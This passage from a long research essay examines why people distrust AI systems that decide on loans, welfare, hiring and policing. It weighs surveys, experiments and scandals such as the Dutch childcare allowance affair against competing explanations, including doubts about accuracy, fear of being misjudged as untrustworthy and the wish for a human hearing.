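Sorting answers this way involves a lot of judgement. Suppose a woman says that a lender's system "would get me wrong". She may mean that its predictions are poor, that it would mark her as a bad risk when she isn't one, or that it would give her no chance to explain a missed payment. To find out which, an interviewer could ask whether she would mind a mistake in her favour, and whether she would still object if the system judged her correctly.

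Many of the real answers are just as ambiguous. One woman told Pew that facts about populations do not apply to individuals, and gave the example of body mass index, which classes a heavy bodybuilder as obese. Her example combines an inaccurate measurement, a miscategorisation and a failure to look at the person. Another woman objected to CV screening because "you are taking away the human component", but she illustrated this with a wrongful rejection, in which the computer turns down a well-qualified applicant because he or she could not afford a professional CV writer.

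British participants gave similar answers in CDEI's *AI Governance* (2022), for which the research company BritainThinks held discussions with 41 people. They imagined that HMRC, the UK's tax authority, used AI to flag possible fraud to its investigators. One participant wanted to know what had caused the flag in order to "clear my name". This was about as close as anyone came to the fear that Knowles and colleagues describe. Another said that someone who had suddenly come into money might have a "reasonable excuse", which a human could understand, and that talking to the investigator would be a chance to check whether the AI was working correctly.

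These participants wanted to speak to someone so that they could explain their side, but they did not simply trust humans more. They had little confidence that either the AI or the investigators would notice the AI's errors.

Researchers also have to choose how to classify such answers. In the 2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 63% of people on the left and 45% on the right worried that police facial recognition could lead to false accusations. Sippy and colleagues counted this as concern about inaccuracy, but Knowles and colleagues could reasonably count it as fear of miscategorisation.

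### Concerns people chose from a list

In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute gave people a list of possible concerns about each use of AI and let them tick as many as they liked. A dash in the table means the concern was not on the list for that use.

| Concern | Job applications | Loans | Welfare | Cancer scans | Police facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff will rely on it too much instead of their own judgement | 64% | 51% | 47% | 56% | 46% |
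| It will take less account of individual circumstances than staff do | 61% | 52% | 55% | – | – |
| It will be hard to understand how it reaches decisions | 52% | 49% | 45% | 32% | – |
| It will be hard to know who is responsible for a mistake | 40% | 43% | 47% | 47% | 48% |
| It will be less accurate than staff | 39% | 21% | 29% | 19% | 13% |
| A mistake will lead to innocent people being wrongly accused | – | – | – | – | 54% |

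The loan figures are a problem for the view that people mainly doubt the technology. More people expected AI to be better than bank staff at predicting repayment (29%) than expected it to be worse (21%), yet 52% worried that it would take less account of individual circumstances. Some of them may have meant that AI would misjudge unusual applicants. That is still a doubt about accuracy, but it does not necessarily mean they thought AI would do worse overall.

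The worry about over-reliance is harder to interpret, because people may fear that staff will stop catching the computer's mistakes or that nobody will exercise any judgement at all. People can also worry about over-reliance without opposing the technology. In the 2024 survey, 64% had this worry about cancer scans, a use of AI that most people welcomed. The share with the same worry about welfare decisions had risen to 60%, level with the share worried about individual circumstances.

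The best evidence that people fear miscategorisation comes from answers about facial recognition, where 54% worried about false accusations but only 13% thought the technology less accurate than the police. People can evidently fear a machine's mistakes without thinking it makes more of them. The wording may have inflated the 54%, however, because respondents had to suppose that the technology had made a mistake. The lists of options for loans, welfare and jobs didn't include wrongly rejecting applicants, so they can't show how common that fear is.

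### What people say after weeks of discussion

Most people have given little thought to automated decisions before a pollster asks about them. BritainThinks tried to address this in 2021 by having 32 people learn about algorithms and discuss them over four weeks. Participants were fairly relaxed about a system that checks number plates in a car park, but they gave an average trust rating of only 3.9 out of 10 to one that scores video interviews for public sector jobs.

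Participants worried that the hiring system might miss suitable candidates, that others might cheat it, that candidates could not build a rapport with anyone, and that rejected candidates might get no feedback. They also assumed that the public sector could not afford the best technology, and so expected its algorithms to be less accurate. This is a doubt about the technology, but better results from a private company's system would do little to remove it.

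More information did not reassure everyone. A man whom BritainThinks calls Randeep gave the hiring system a score of 2 at the start and 1 at the end. The reason he gave for wanting a human involved was accuracy. He said that without human contact the system "would not give you an exact profile".

### Privacy and other reasons

Concern about privacy does not fit any of the three explanations. An applicant can object to a lender studying her online purchases even if the decision is correct and a named employee takes responsibility for it. In the discussions about tax fraud, 25 of the 40 participants who gave a view thought it unfair for the system to use people's social media posts. Even participants who thought this unfair accepted that the posts might help identify people breaking the rules.

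People ask for both individual consideration and privacy, but a system has to know about someone's circumstances to take account of them. Trying to give people individual consideration may therefore offend those who want to keep their lives private.

Privacy also came up in the June 2026 survey by King's College London and RAi UK, in which 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used. Concern about data privacy, security and compliance was the most common reason, but only 29% chose it. Another 22% preferred to keep working as they already did. Lack of skill doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because RAi UK reports that Generation Z were overwhelmingly confident in their ability to use AI but more likely than older people to limit their use.

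These are reasons for not using AI rather than for rejecting its decisions. People have much less control over the information a lender's model has about them than over what they tell a chatbot. In the same survey, 70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

When people can say anything they like about AI, they mention other subjects more often than decisions about themselves. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,263 UK adults what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Productivity came up in 53% of the interviews, scams and other misuse in 32%, jobs in 31% and privacy in 18%. None of the 14 themes in YouGov's analysis was specifically about AI refusing someone a loan or a benefit. The closest was about keeping humans in charge of sensitive or high-stakes matters.

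This is weak evidence that people don't mind such decisions, because the opening question was about AI in general. The participants had also volunteered to talk to an AI interviewer, which probably excluded some of the people who most dislike dealing with AI.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence of causes

Ready-made lists influence which reasons people give. When the two British institutes listed unclear responsibility as a possible concern about loans, 43% ticked it. None of the main reasons Pew's respondents volunteered concerned who is responsible for a mistake. The surveys also differ in country, date and the systems they describe, but people probably tick some concerns they would not have thought of themselves. If so, the British figures may exaggerate how much the wish for accountability contributes to distrust.

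Lists can also leave out reasons that matter. The institutes acknowledge that theirs were not exhaustive, and very few people used the space for adding other concerns. The leading reason can also differ between surveys. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, the biggest barrier to using AI was a lack of trust in its content, which 38% mentioned, whereas privacy and security came first in the King's College London survey.

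People may also dislike a system first and find reasons afterwards. For seven of the eight uses of AI in the 2024 survey by the two institutes, people with authoritarian views were less likely than those with libertarian views to say that AI would improve speed and efficiency. The exception was police facial recognition, which authoritarians particularly liked. Sippy and colleagues suggest that support for a use of AI shapes the benefits and risks people see in it. Beliefs about speed could instead affect support, but it would then be odd for the pattern to reverse only for facial recognition.

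If a stated reason is the real cause of someone's distrust, addressing it should reduce that distrust. But the students' doubts about recorded videos in the research by Newman and colleagues suggest that a person who complains that a system ignores her circumstances may not accept one that asks about them.

Fear of looking untrustworthy may be especially hard to detect by asking. Someone who tells an interviewer that a bank's computer might classify her as dishonest may worry about sounding as if she has something to hide, and it is easier to say that computers make mistakes or that everyone is different. But a defender of almost any theory could say that people are hiding their real reasons. People rarely mention this fear, which is therefore still slight evidence against Knowles and colleagues' explanation, though it would be much stronger evidence if the surveys had asked about the fear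 directly.

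## Whether distrust follows the risk and experience of wrongful refusal

If people distrust AI because they fear that it will wrongly mark them as untrustworthy, the people it is most likely to misjudge should distrust it most. If this fear also explains why people prefer human decision-makers, a refusal by AI should upset them more than the same refusal by a person. Researchers can test both predictions without relying on the reasons people give for their distrust. The results so far give the theory only modest support. Minorities and people on low incomes are often warier of AI, but some of them expect worse treatment from humans, and experiments have not shown that a refusal upsets people more when it comes from AI.

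### Ethnicity and income

The clearest British evidence of a difference between ethnic groups concerns police facial recognition. In the 2024 survey, NatCen found that 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about it, compared with 39% of all adults. Sippy and colleagues connect this to growing evidence that the technology is biased against minority ethnic groups. If a system wrongly matches Black people's faces more often than white people's, it is more likely to send the police after an innocent Black person. Greater concern among Black people is therefore consistent with the theory that distrust follows risk.

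Doubt about the technology itself predicts the same thing, because a system can be accurate on average and still be less accurate for Black people. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the police more than the software. Someone who expects the police to stop her without good reason may dislike any tool that helps them do it. Respondents said how concerned they were about this use of AI, but they were not asked whether they would rather have officers pick suspects out of a crowd by eye.

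People from low-income backgrounds were also more concerned than people with higher incomes about all eight uses of AI in the survey, and saw fewer benefits in them. NatCen reports that people lower down the socioeconomic scale trusted AI systems less and more often felt that AI was entrenching inequality. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that people with higher household incomes were more likely to favour AI reviewing job applications.

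People on low incomes have more reason to worry about being wrongly refused a benefit or a loan. But the eight uses also included cancer scans, robotic care assistants and driverless cars, none of which involves deciding whether someone can be trusted. Fear of being miscategorised can't explain why poorer people worry more about driverless cars. An earlier analysis of the same survey linked attitudes to digital skills as well as to income and ethnicity, so part of the income gap may arise because poorer people are less comfortable with technology. The theory would have better support if the income gap were much wider for welfare and loans than for cancer scans and driverless cars.

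### When people expect bias from humans

The people AI is likely to misjudge are often the people humans misjudge too. A Black job applicant who fears a biased algorithm may fear a biased recruiter more.

In a December 2022 survey of 11,004 American adults, 64% of Black adults and 30% of White adults called racial bias in hiring a major problem (Pew Research Center, *Most Americans say racial bias is a problem in the workplace*). Among people who saw it as a problem, 53% thought greater use of AI would reduce it, 13% thought AI would make it worse, and 32% expected little change.

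Black adults were the most sceptical. Capital B, a news organisation, reports that 47% of Black adults who saw a problem thought AI could improve things, compared with 54% of White and Hispanic adults and 64% of Asian adults. Another 20% expected AI to make things worse, about twice the share in the other groups. Yet Black, Hispanic and Asian adults were all more likely than White adults to say they would apply to an employer that used AI in hiring, which 66% of Americans would not want to do.

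These answers make sense if people are comparing AI with human employers and consider both flawed. A Black woman in her sixties told Pew that an employer would notice her race before studying her credentials, and that a properly programmed AI could end much discrimination. A Hispanic man in his forties thought AI was "a mask to embed the racism and sexism that already exists". Fear of unfair judgement can therefore push people towards AI or away from it. Willingness to apply is an imperfect measure of trust, however, because someone who badly needs a job may apply to an employer whose methods she dislikes.

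Reminding people of inequality can change whether they prefer a doctor or an algorithm to make decisions about their care. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants imagined that they were severely short of breath and had to choose between two hospitals with scarce supplies, one where a doctor decided which patients had priority and one where an algorithm did. Some participants first read that the disease was harming Black people, other minorities or poor migrant workers much more than everyone else. The table shows results from two of the American experiments.

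| Participants and measure | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| Black: average preference, from 1 (doctor) to 5 (algorithm) | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| White: average preference, from 1 (doctor) to 5 (algorithm) | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Black, Latino and Indigenous: chose the algorithm | 21% | 33% |
| White: chose the algorithm | 17% | 20% |

Without the information, Black participants in the first of these experiments favoured the doctor over the algorithm about as strongly as White participants did, although they belonged to a group with more reason to fear unfair treatment. With the information, Black participants had little preference on average.

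The text in that experiment also mentioned evidence that white doctors tend to under-diagnose African American patients, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers were looking for. In the other experiment in the table, which left this out, minority participants still became more likely to choose the algorithm, but two thirds chose the doctor even after reading about the death rates.

It is less certain that the information affected disadvantaged people more than others. The difference was clear in the first American experiment but not statistically significant in the other two. In Singapore, the information affected students who placed themselves low on the social ladder but not those who placed themselves high. Participants read nothing about biased algorithms. Reading about one that the researchers mention, which systematically under-diagnosed Black patients, could have had the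 opposite effect. The experiments also concern unfair treatment in general rather than the specific fear that Knowles and colleagues describe, because a hospital that ranks patients by medical need is not judging their honesty.

*External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports a similar pattern in seven experiments with 961 people. Participants who attributed inequality to external causes were more inclined to prefer algorithmic decisions in settings such as health care and recruitment. But people can prefer an algorithm for other reasons. Chugunova and Luhan found that concern about human bias did not explain why most of their participants wanted an algorithm to redistribute earnings.

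People's attitudes to an algorithm also depend on which groups it favours. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 people about algorithms that help humans decide on hiring or bail. Some algorithms treated all groups alike, some favoured historically privileged groups, and some favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination. People of every race and political leaning liked the algorithms that treated all groups alike and condemned those that favoured privileged groups.

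In the bail experiment, members of racial minorities rated an algorithm that favoured marginalised groups as highly as an even-handed one, while members of the racial majority rated it as badly as one that favoured the privileged. So minority participants judged algorithms by whom they were likely to wrong. They did not object to using algorithms in bail decisions as such, even though a high risk score there is a very clear sign of distrust.

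### Wrongful accusations on a large scale

None of these studies concerns people who have lived through a serious wrongful refusal, as tens of thousands of Dutch parents have. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and from the mid-2000s until 2019 it wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters or ordered them to repay money they needed. A parent who had left out a signature or paid slightly less than her share of the bill could have to return a whole year's allowance. Families on low incomes received the largest allowances, so they often had the most to repay.

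From 2013, the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk that they were wrong or fraudulent. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then examined high-scoring applications by hand, but they could not see from the model why a score was high. A parent could therefore come under suspicion partly because of her nationality, without the official handling her file knowing it.

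Officials also recorded many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, so those parents could not get an ordinary repayment plan. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often could not find out. Some fell deep into debt or lost their homes. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

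This closely matches what Knowles and colleagues have in mind. The state marked honest people as cheats, which made their lives harder in other ways, and they had little chance to clear their names. But the model was only part of the cause. Officials had pursued parents before it existed, sometimes stopping payments to families because they suspected the families' childcare agency. People had also chosen the harsh rule that a small error could cost a whole year's allowance, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. Many parents could not have known that a computer had scored them. They had at least as much reason to distrust the tax authority and the courts as to distrust AI.

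The American state of Indiana had a smaller scandal of this kind. In 2006, it hired a group of companies led by IBM to modernise its welfare system, under a ten-year contract worth more than $1 billion. Call centres, online forms and central document processing replaced much of the work of local caseworkers. People could lose their benefits for "failure to cooperate" if their documents went missing or they missed a telephone appointment. They could therefore be blamed for the system's mistakes without any prediction that they would cheat. The state cancelled the contract in 2009.

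The British Post Office case involved faulty accounting software, not AI. From 1999, a system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls in the accounts of local post offices where no money was missing. The Post Office believed the software over the people who ran the branches, and British courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting. Investigators and prosecutors inferred from the false shortfalls that the branch managers were dishonest; Horizon itself gave nobody a risk score.

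These cases clearly caused harm, but their effect on trust in AI is much harder to establish. A good test would measure trust in AI before and after the accusations, both in families an authority wrongly accused and in similar families it left alone. National polls are a poor substitute. Concern about AI in welfare rose by fifteen points between the two British surveys. A television drama made the Post Office case front-page news during that period, in January 2024, and may have contributed to the rise. But NatCen found that concern also rose for four of the five other uses it compared, and the public discovered ChatGPT over the same period. A scandal can also make more people aware of such systems without changing the views of those who already knew about them, as may have happened after the A-level results of 2020.

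### How people react to a refusal

Experiments can measure reactions to a refusal more directly, though with far less at stake. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied 579 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers read that the site was testing an algorithm to decide who would get a "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. They submitted their worker ID and were told that the algorithm had passed or failed them. The researchers had in fact assigned the results at random, and told the workers so at the end.

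Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair, on a seven-point scale, than those who passed. The experiment also varied which error rates workers were shown for the algorithm. Some saw roughly equal rates for all groups, while others saw large differences, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The unequal rates lowered fairness ratings by only 0.41 points. On these figures, someone who passed under a biased algorithm would usually rate it fairer than someone who failed under an even-handed one would rate theirs.

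A refusal clearly affects how people judge a system, but several features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the reaction to feeling insulted. Workers who failed lost access to better-paid tasks, and people often think a process is unfair when it costs them money. Even workers who had expected to fail rated the algorithm lower when they did, though they had less reason to feel misjudged. The drop was statistically clearer among those who had expected to pass, but there were nearly three times as many of them, which makes any effect easier to detect. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, race, gender and age made no clear overall difference to how fair workers thought the algorithm was, although women reacted more strongly to failing than men did.

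No one in the experiment received a purely human decision, so it cannot show whether failing would have hurt less if a person had decided. The closest comparison is between workers told that the algorithm alone made the final decision and workers told that staff would consider its result case by case. Failing lowered perceived fairness by 0.42 points more among those told that staff would be involved. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if refusals by machines were especially hurtful.

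In ten studies of consumers, reported in *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues found that people reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human. The difference was smaller for rejections. Managers had not predicted this pattern, and it does not fit the theory of miscategorisation either. If people took an algorithm's refusal as a special insult, the difference should be largest for rejections.

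The researchers attribute the pattern to how people explain acceptance and rejection. People find it easier to credit an acceptance to their own merits when a human has chosen them. After a rejection, they blame the decision maker "no matter who or what made the decision", according to Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school. The publication attributes this to a wish to protect their self-worth.

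This explanation is consistent with part of the theory. If people protect their self-worth after a rejection, the rejection must threaten it, so a refusal may well feel like a judgement of one's character, though it seems to feel much the same from a person as from a machine. The findings also fit the wish for individual consideration, because being accepted is a compliment when someone has looked at your application, but mostly means that you met the criteria when a formula decides.

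However, the studies compared reactions to particular decisions, while Knowles and colleagues describe resentment that builds over many refusals, each making the next more likely. Someone who can shrug off one rejection by blaming the computer may, after ten, find that harder or come to hate computers.

### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

People also tend to be less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In one study, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either a human resources specialist or an algorithm had given female applicants lower ratings. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist gave the ratings and 61 when the algorithm did.

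The difference in outrage came from the motives that participants saw behind the ratings. They thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, and the difference disappeared once the researchers took this into account. An insult usually depends on what someone thinks of you, so a refusal should feel less insulting from an algorithm than from a person if people believe the algorithm has no opinion of them.

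Outrage at the company showed a different pattern. In another of the studies, participants reported their outrage before and after learning of the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company (0 to 100) | Human specialist | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before participants learned of the discrimination | 11 | 24 |
| After they learned of it | 60 | 65 |

News of the discrimination raised outrage less when an algorithm was responsible, but outrage at the company that used one was higher to begin with. By the end, outrage did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the two cases. Some people evidently object to an employer's use of an algorithm before it has wronged anybody. Measuring outrage only after the discrimination would have missed this.

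The participants were observers, not women the company had turned down. An observer can calmly judge that software bears no ill will, but an applicant it rejected may not care about its motives. The finding about motives is also in dispute. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought algorithms were more motivated by sexism than humans who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups can't fully explain the contradiction.

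Together with the consumer studies, the weaker outrage counts against the idea that people generally feel more insulted by a machine's refusal than by a person's. It counts less against the idea that a refusal makes them distrust the organisation, because in Knowles and colleagues' theory the organisation chooses how cautious its system will be.

### When equally good models disagree

Some classifications depend on little more than which model an organisation happened to choose. Two models can be equally accurate but wrong about different people, so one may reject an applicant whom the other would accept. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, cite estimates for data from COMPAS, the American risk score for defendants. Depending on the type of model, between 44% and 69% of the people in the data could get a different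 prediction from another model that was about as good.

A person who fears being misjudged should be alarmed to learn that an equally good AI model would often disagree with the one judging them. Meyer and colleagues explained this to 358 American adults, who rated the fairness of an AI system before and after the explanation. Each participant considered one of eight uses, including choosing people for tax audits, detecting tumours and putting employees on probation. Average fairness ratings did not change significantly. Participants became slightly less confident that the system would make good and fair decisions, but slightly more willing to say that using it was appropriate.

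Participants did care about what happened to people on whom the models disagreed. When they chose between pairs of ways to settle such cases, they picked a human expert 79.5% of the time it was on offer, more often than any other option. They picked a random choice only 28% of the time. Always giving the person the worse outcome was the only option that did not do significantly better than a random choice.

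That unpopular option is roughly what a distrustful system does, since it resolves doubt against the person it is judging. People's dislike of it fits Knowles and colleagues' account better than the unchanged fairness ratings do. People found the option more acceptable when little was at stake, which also makes sense if they are thinking about the harm to someone who deserved a better decision.

The participants never learned that their result depended on the choice of model. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would make the system seem less fair, much as failing did for the workers on Mechanical Turk. An applicant who discovers that an equally good model would have accepted her can no longer assume that the refusal reflects anything about her, and the bank would struggle to explain why it used the model that refused her.

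## Whether human review, appeals and fewer wrongful refusals restore trust

Each explanation of the distrust suggests a different remedy: proof that the AI's decisions are accurate, fewer wrongful refusals, or a person who considers the case and is accountable for the result.

Trying out the remedies therefore tests the explanations, as long as each remedy changes only one thing, but human review usually changes several. A loan officer might catch the software's mistakes, excuse a missed payment and take responsibility for the decision, so a rise in trust after a bank hired reviewers would fit all three explanations.

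### What Knowles and colleagues propose

Knowles and colleagues suggest four changes, based on D'Cruz's idea of humble trust. One is to seek more information about people whose records are unclear. Some lenders in East Africa, for example, use mobile phone data to assess customers who have no bank account. Credit agencies already let people add a note to their file, but the note can't exceed 200 words, and it may draw attention to the problem it explains. The researchers knew of no system that processed such notes automatically.

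An organisation could also grant some borderline requests to see what happens. An employer might interview a few of the candidates its software rejected and use the results to correct the software. In a more elaborate version, a lender starts with a lenient threshold that admits people it would normally refuse, then tightens it as it learns how they behave.

The other two proposals are to give wrongful refusals more weight when setting the threshold, and to refer uncertain cases to a person, who might also talk to the applicant. Referring uncertain cases works only if the system can tell which cases are uncertain. Knowles and colleagues warn that modern neural networks are often overconfident, and an overconfident system would itself decide many cases that a person should see.

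### What the proposals would cost a bank

In the earlier loan example, wrongful grants cost the bank ten times as much as wrongful refusals. The bank turns down everyone who scores below 0.05, including 155 of the 900 applicants who would repay.

Suppose a loan officer now reviews everyone who scores between −0.5 and 0.05. She sees about 111 of the 1,000 applicants, about 94 of whom would repay. The software still refuses everyone below −0.5, but only about 60 of them would repay. Nobody the old system would have approved has to be reviewed.

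The table compares this with some of the other proposals. The last column counts each wrongful refusal as one unit and each wrongful grant as ten, and leaves out the cost of the reviews.

| What the bank does | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the threshold of 0.05 | 155 | 15 | 301 |
| Sets the threshold as if a wrongful grant cost only five times as much | 88 | 24 | 328 |
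| Approves half of the 111 unclear cases at random | 107 | 23 | 335 |
| Has an officer review them, who approves everyone | 60 | 31 | 369 |
| Has an officer review them, who is right about 80% of each group | 79 | 18 | 258 |

The officer helps applicants only if she knows something the score leaves out or applies a different standard. About 15% of the people she sees would default, well above the one in eleven (about 9%) at which the bank stops lending. If she had only the score and followed the bank's rule, she would refuse all 111 of them.

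An officer who is right 80% of the time saves the bank about 43 units, where one unit is what the bank loses by turning away a good customer. The reviews pay for themselves if each costs less than about 0.4 units. If she is right less than about 63% of the time, the bank would do better to refuse everyone in the group, even if her time were free.

Approving half the cases at random costs the bank 34 units more than keeping its old threshold. In return, the bank learns how loans turn out for about 55 people it would have refused. That could improve its model, but applicants may dislike the method, since participants in Meyer and colleagues' research much preferred a human expert to a random choice.

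A larger problem for the theory is that applicants can't see most of these changes. A woman who gets a loan because the bank lowered its threshold never learns that she would have been refused under the old one. Knowles and colleagues accept that the public would need to see that organisations value the people they judge, and suggest making human review visible to applicants. Trust might then depend as much on what the bank tells people as on how many applicants it wrongly refuses.

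### What people say would reassure them

In the 2024 survey by the two British institutes, 65% of people said that being able to appeal would make them more comfortable with AI, and 61% said the same about more information on how AI had contributed to a decision.

NatCen describes the 65% as wanting to appeal "to a human", but the Ada Lovelace Institute's announcement mentions only "procedures for appealing decisions". Someone could want an appeal without minding whether a person or another computer hears it, so the figure is strong evidence that people want appeals but weaker evidence that they want a human to hear them.

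These answers are also respondents' predictions of how they would feel. Most people will approve of an extra protection when a pollster mentions no drawbacks, just as most of BCS's respondents said they would trust IT professionals more if those professionals were on a register. The survey doesn't show how comfortable the same people would be after a slow appeal that ended in another refusal.

### Choosing a system to be judged by

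Experiments that make people choose between protections are a better guide to what they value. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather be evaluated by. Each participant made eight choices. The researchers varied the systems' features at random and estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system.

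| Change to the hiring system | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | +28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| A human reconsiders rejections on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
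| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 |

Reducing wrongful rejections clearly matters, as both doubt about the technology and fear of miscategorisation would predict. The experiment can't separate these explanations because wrongful rejections were the only errors it described. It would also have needed to vary how often the system accepted unqualified people.

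For the job seekers, human involvement mattered about as much as removing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. It mattered far less than accuracy in the Exeter choice experiment, perhaps because few of the Exeter respondents would ever need a work visa, while the job seekers were choosing a system that would judge them. The job seekers could also choose a system in which a human made the whole decision after hearing the AI's suggestion.

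The most informative result is that applicants valued appeals about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The researchers could rule out a change of more than three percentage points. If applicants wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate, where a qualified applicant is three times as likely to need one.

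Human involvement also did not become more valuable as the error rate rose. It added 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and 23.9 points when it rejected 30%. Job seekers preferred a human who saw every application to one who saw only those the AI had passed, but by just three points, and this gap did not grow with the error rate. Someone who mainly feared being wrongly rejected by software should care a great deal about whether a person sees the applications it would reject.

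All this supports the view that people want a hearing for its own sake. But Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may doubt that an employer with a bad system would run a good appeals process. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate suggests. People may also have counted the good features in each description without working out how they would combine.

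The participants chose between hypothetical systems and could not reject both, so the results show which one they preferred, not whether they trusted it. On a five-point scale, their belief that AI hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85, while their intention to apply to employers that use it averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but would apply anyway, so an employer could keep receiving applications from people who do not accept its system.

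### Appeals and human oversight

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested an arrangement very close to the proposal to pass uncertain cases to a person. They told 267 people that a bank had rejected a loan application from someone called Kim. They described the process to some participants as fully automated, and told others that an employee checked any decision in which the software had low confidence. They also varied whether Kim received an explanation and whether Kim could contest the decision.

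Oversight by an employee made no difference to how fair people thought the procedure was. The data were about seven times more likely if human oversight had no effect than if it had one. Further analysis suggested that oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

The right to contest the decision, by contrast, had a strong effect. It made little difference whether Kim could object and add information for the original decision maker or ask a new person to decide again. Explanations made people think the bank had informed Kim more fairly, but did not clearly improve their view of the procedure overall.

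This result weakens the case for the review band as a way of winning trust, but does not settle it. The experiment measured perceived fairness rather than trust, and participants were judging the treatment of a fictional stranger. Under the bank's policy, an employee saw only some applications, so participants could not assume that anyone had looked at Kim's. They might have reacted differently if the bank had said that an employee had read the file and spoken to Kim. When asked what would make the process fairer, 75 of the 267 wanted more human involvement, and some suggested having a person handle borderline cases.

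Appeals did not satisfy people completely either. Participants rated how much of a voice Kim had on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −1.84 without an appeal, and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on its form. An earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that none of the appeals it tested made a decision seem fairer.

Involving a human seems to make more difference when that person has the final say. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people read about a city that used AI to look for illegal holiday rentals. The AI either made the decision itself or flagged suspicious cases for an official to decide. Participants rated the decision maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, which many researchers treat as the basis of trust.

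The official working with AI scored higher than AI alone on all three. The benevolence score was −0.49, compared with −1.68 for AI alone, on a scale from −3 to 3, so people thought even the official had little concern for those under suspicion. The researchers suggest this may be because people can't switch to another city government, as a rejected borrower can go to another bank.

Decision makers who seemed more able and more honest also seemed fairer, but benevolence made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other two qualities. The official's advantage is therefore not proof that people mainly want compassion. People may prefer a human partly because they expect a human to make better decisions, which is what someone who doubts the technology would think.

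Another reason people want human review has little to do with trust. Lyons, Miller and Velloso argue in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023) that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. In their online study, this preference was stronger among people who wanted more control over their lives. An applicant who hopes to persuade an official may want an appeal even if the first decision was correct.

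### When people learn that they can't appeal

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured trust in the government rather than in AI. They gave about 1,200 people in the UK short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some read about human officials, and others read about AI that did routine work and brought practical benefits. Further versions followed the benefits with a paragraph about a risk, in one case that people might not be able to challenge the AI's decisions.

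Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. Good performance can therefore increase trust, as we would expect if people distrust AI decisions because they doubt the technology. But the same description also made people feel they had less control over government decisions. When the description included the warning about challenges, trust fell below its level among those who read about human officials, and the feeling of lost control rose to 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.14 in that group.

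The experiment showed that trust falls when people learn that an appeal may be impossible. It did not test whether a right of appeal restores trust, because no version described AI with a good appeals process. Warnings that the government might become dependent on AI, or that nobody could see how the AI reached its decisions, had similar effects, so perhaps almost any serious warning would have reduced trust by about as much.

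None of these experiments followed real applicants before and after an organisation changed its system. They also measured different things, including choice, fairness, qualities associated with trust, and trust in the government.

In a convincing trial, a bank would randomly assign applicants to its usual process, a lower approval threshold, a review by an employee or a right of appeal. It would then ask both accepted and refused applicants how much they trusted the process. People who appealed and lost would be especially informative, because their answers would help show whether a hearing builds trust even when it doesn't lead to a loan.

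### Whether reviewers make better decisions

A reviewer could win people's trust without deserving it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants read case files and made pretrial decisions about defendants. Seeing a risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the gap between racial groups. Participants tended to stay close to the score, so their decisions followed its pattern. The book also cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

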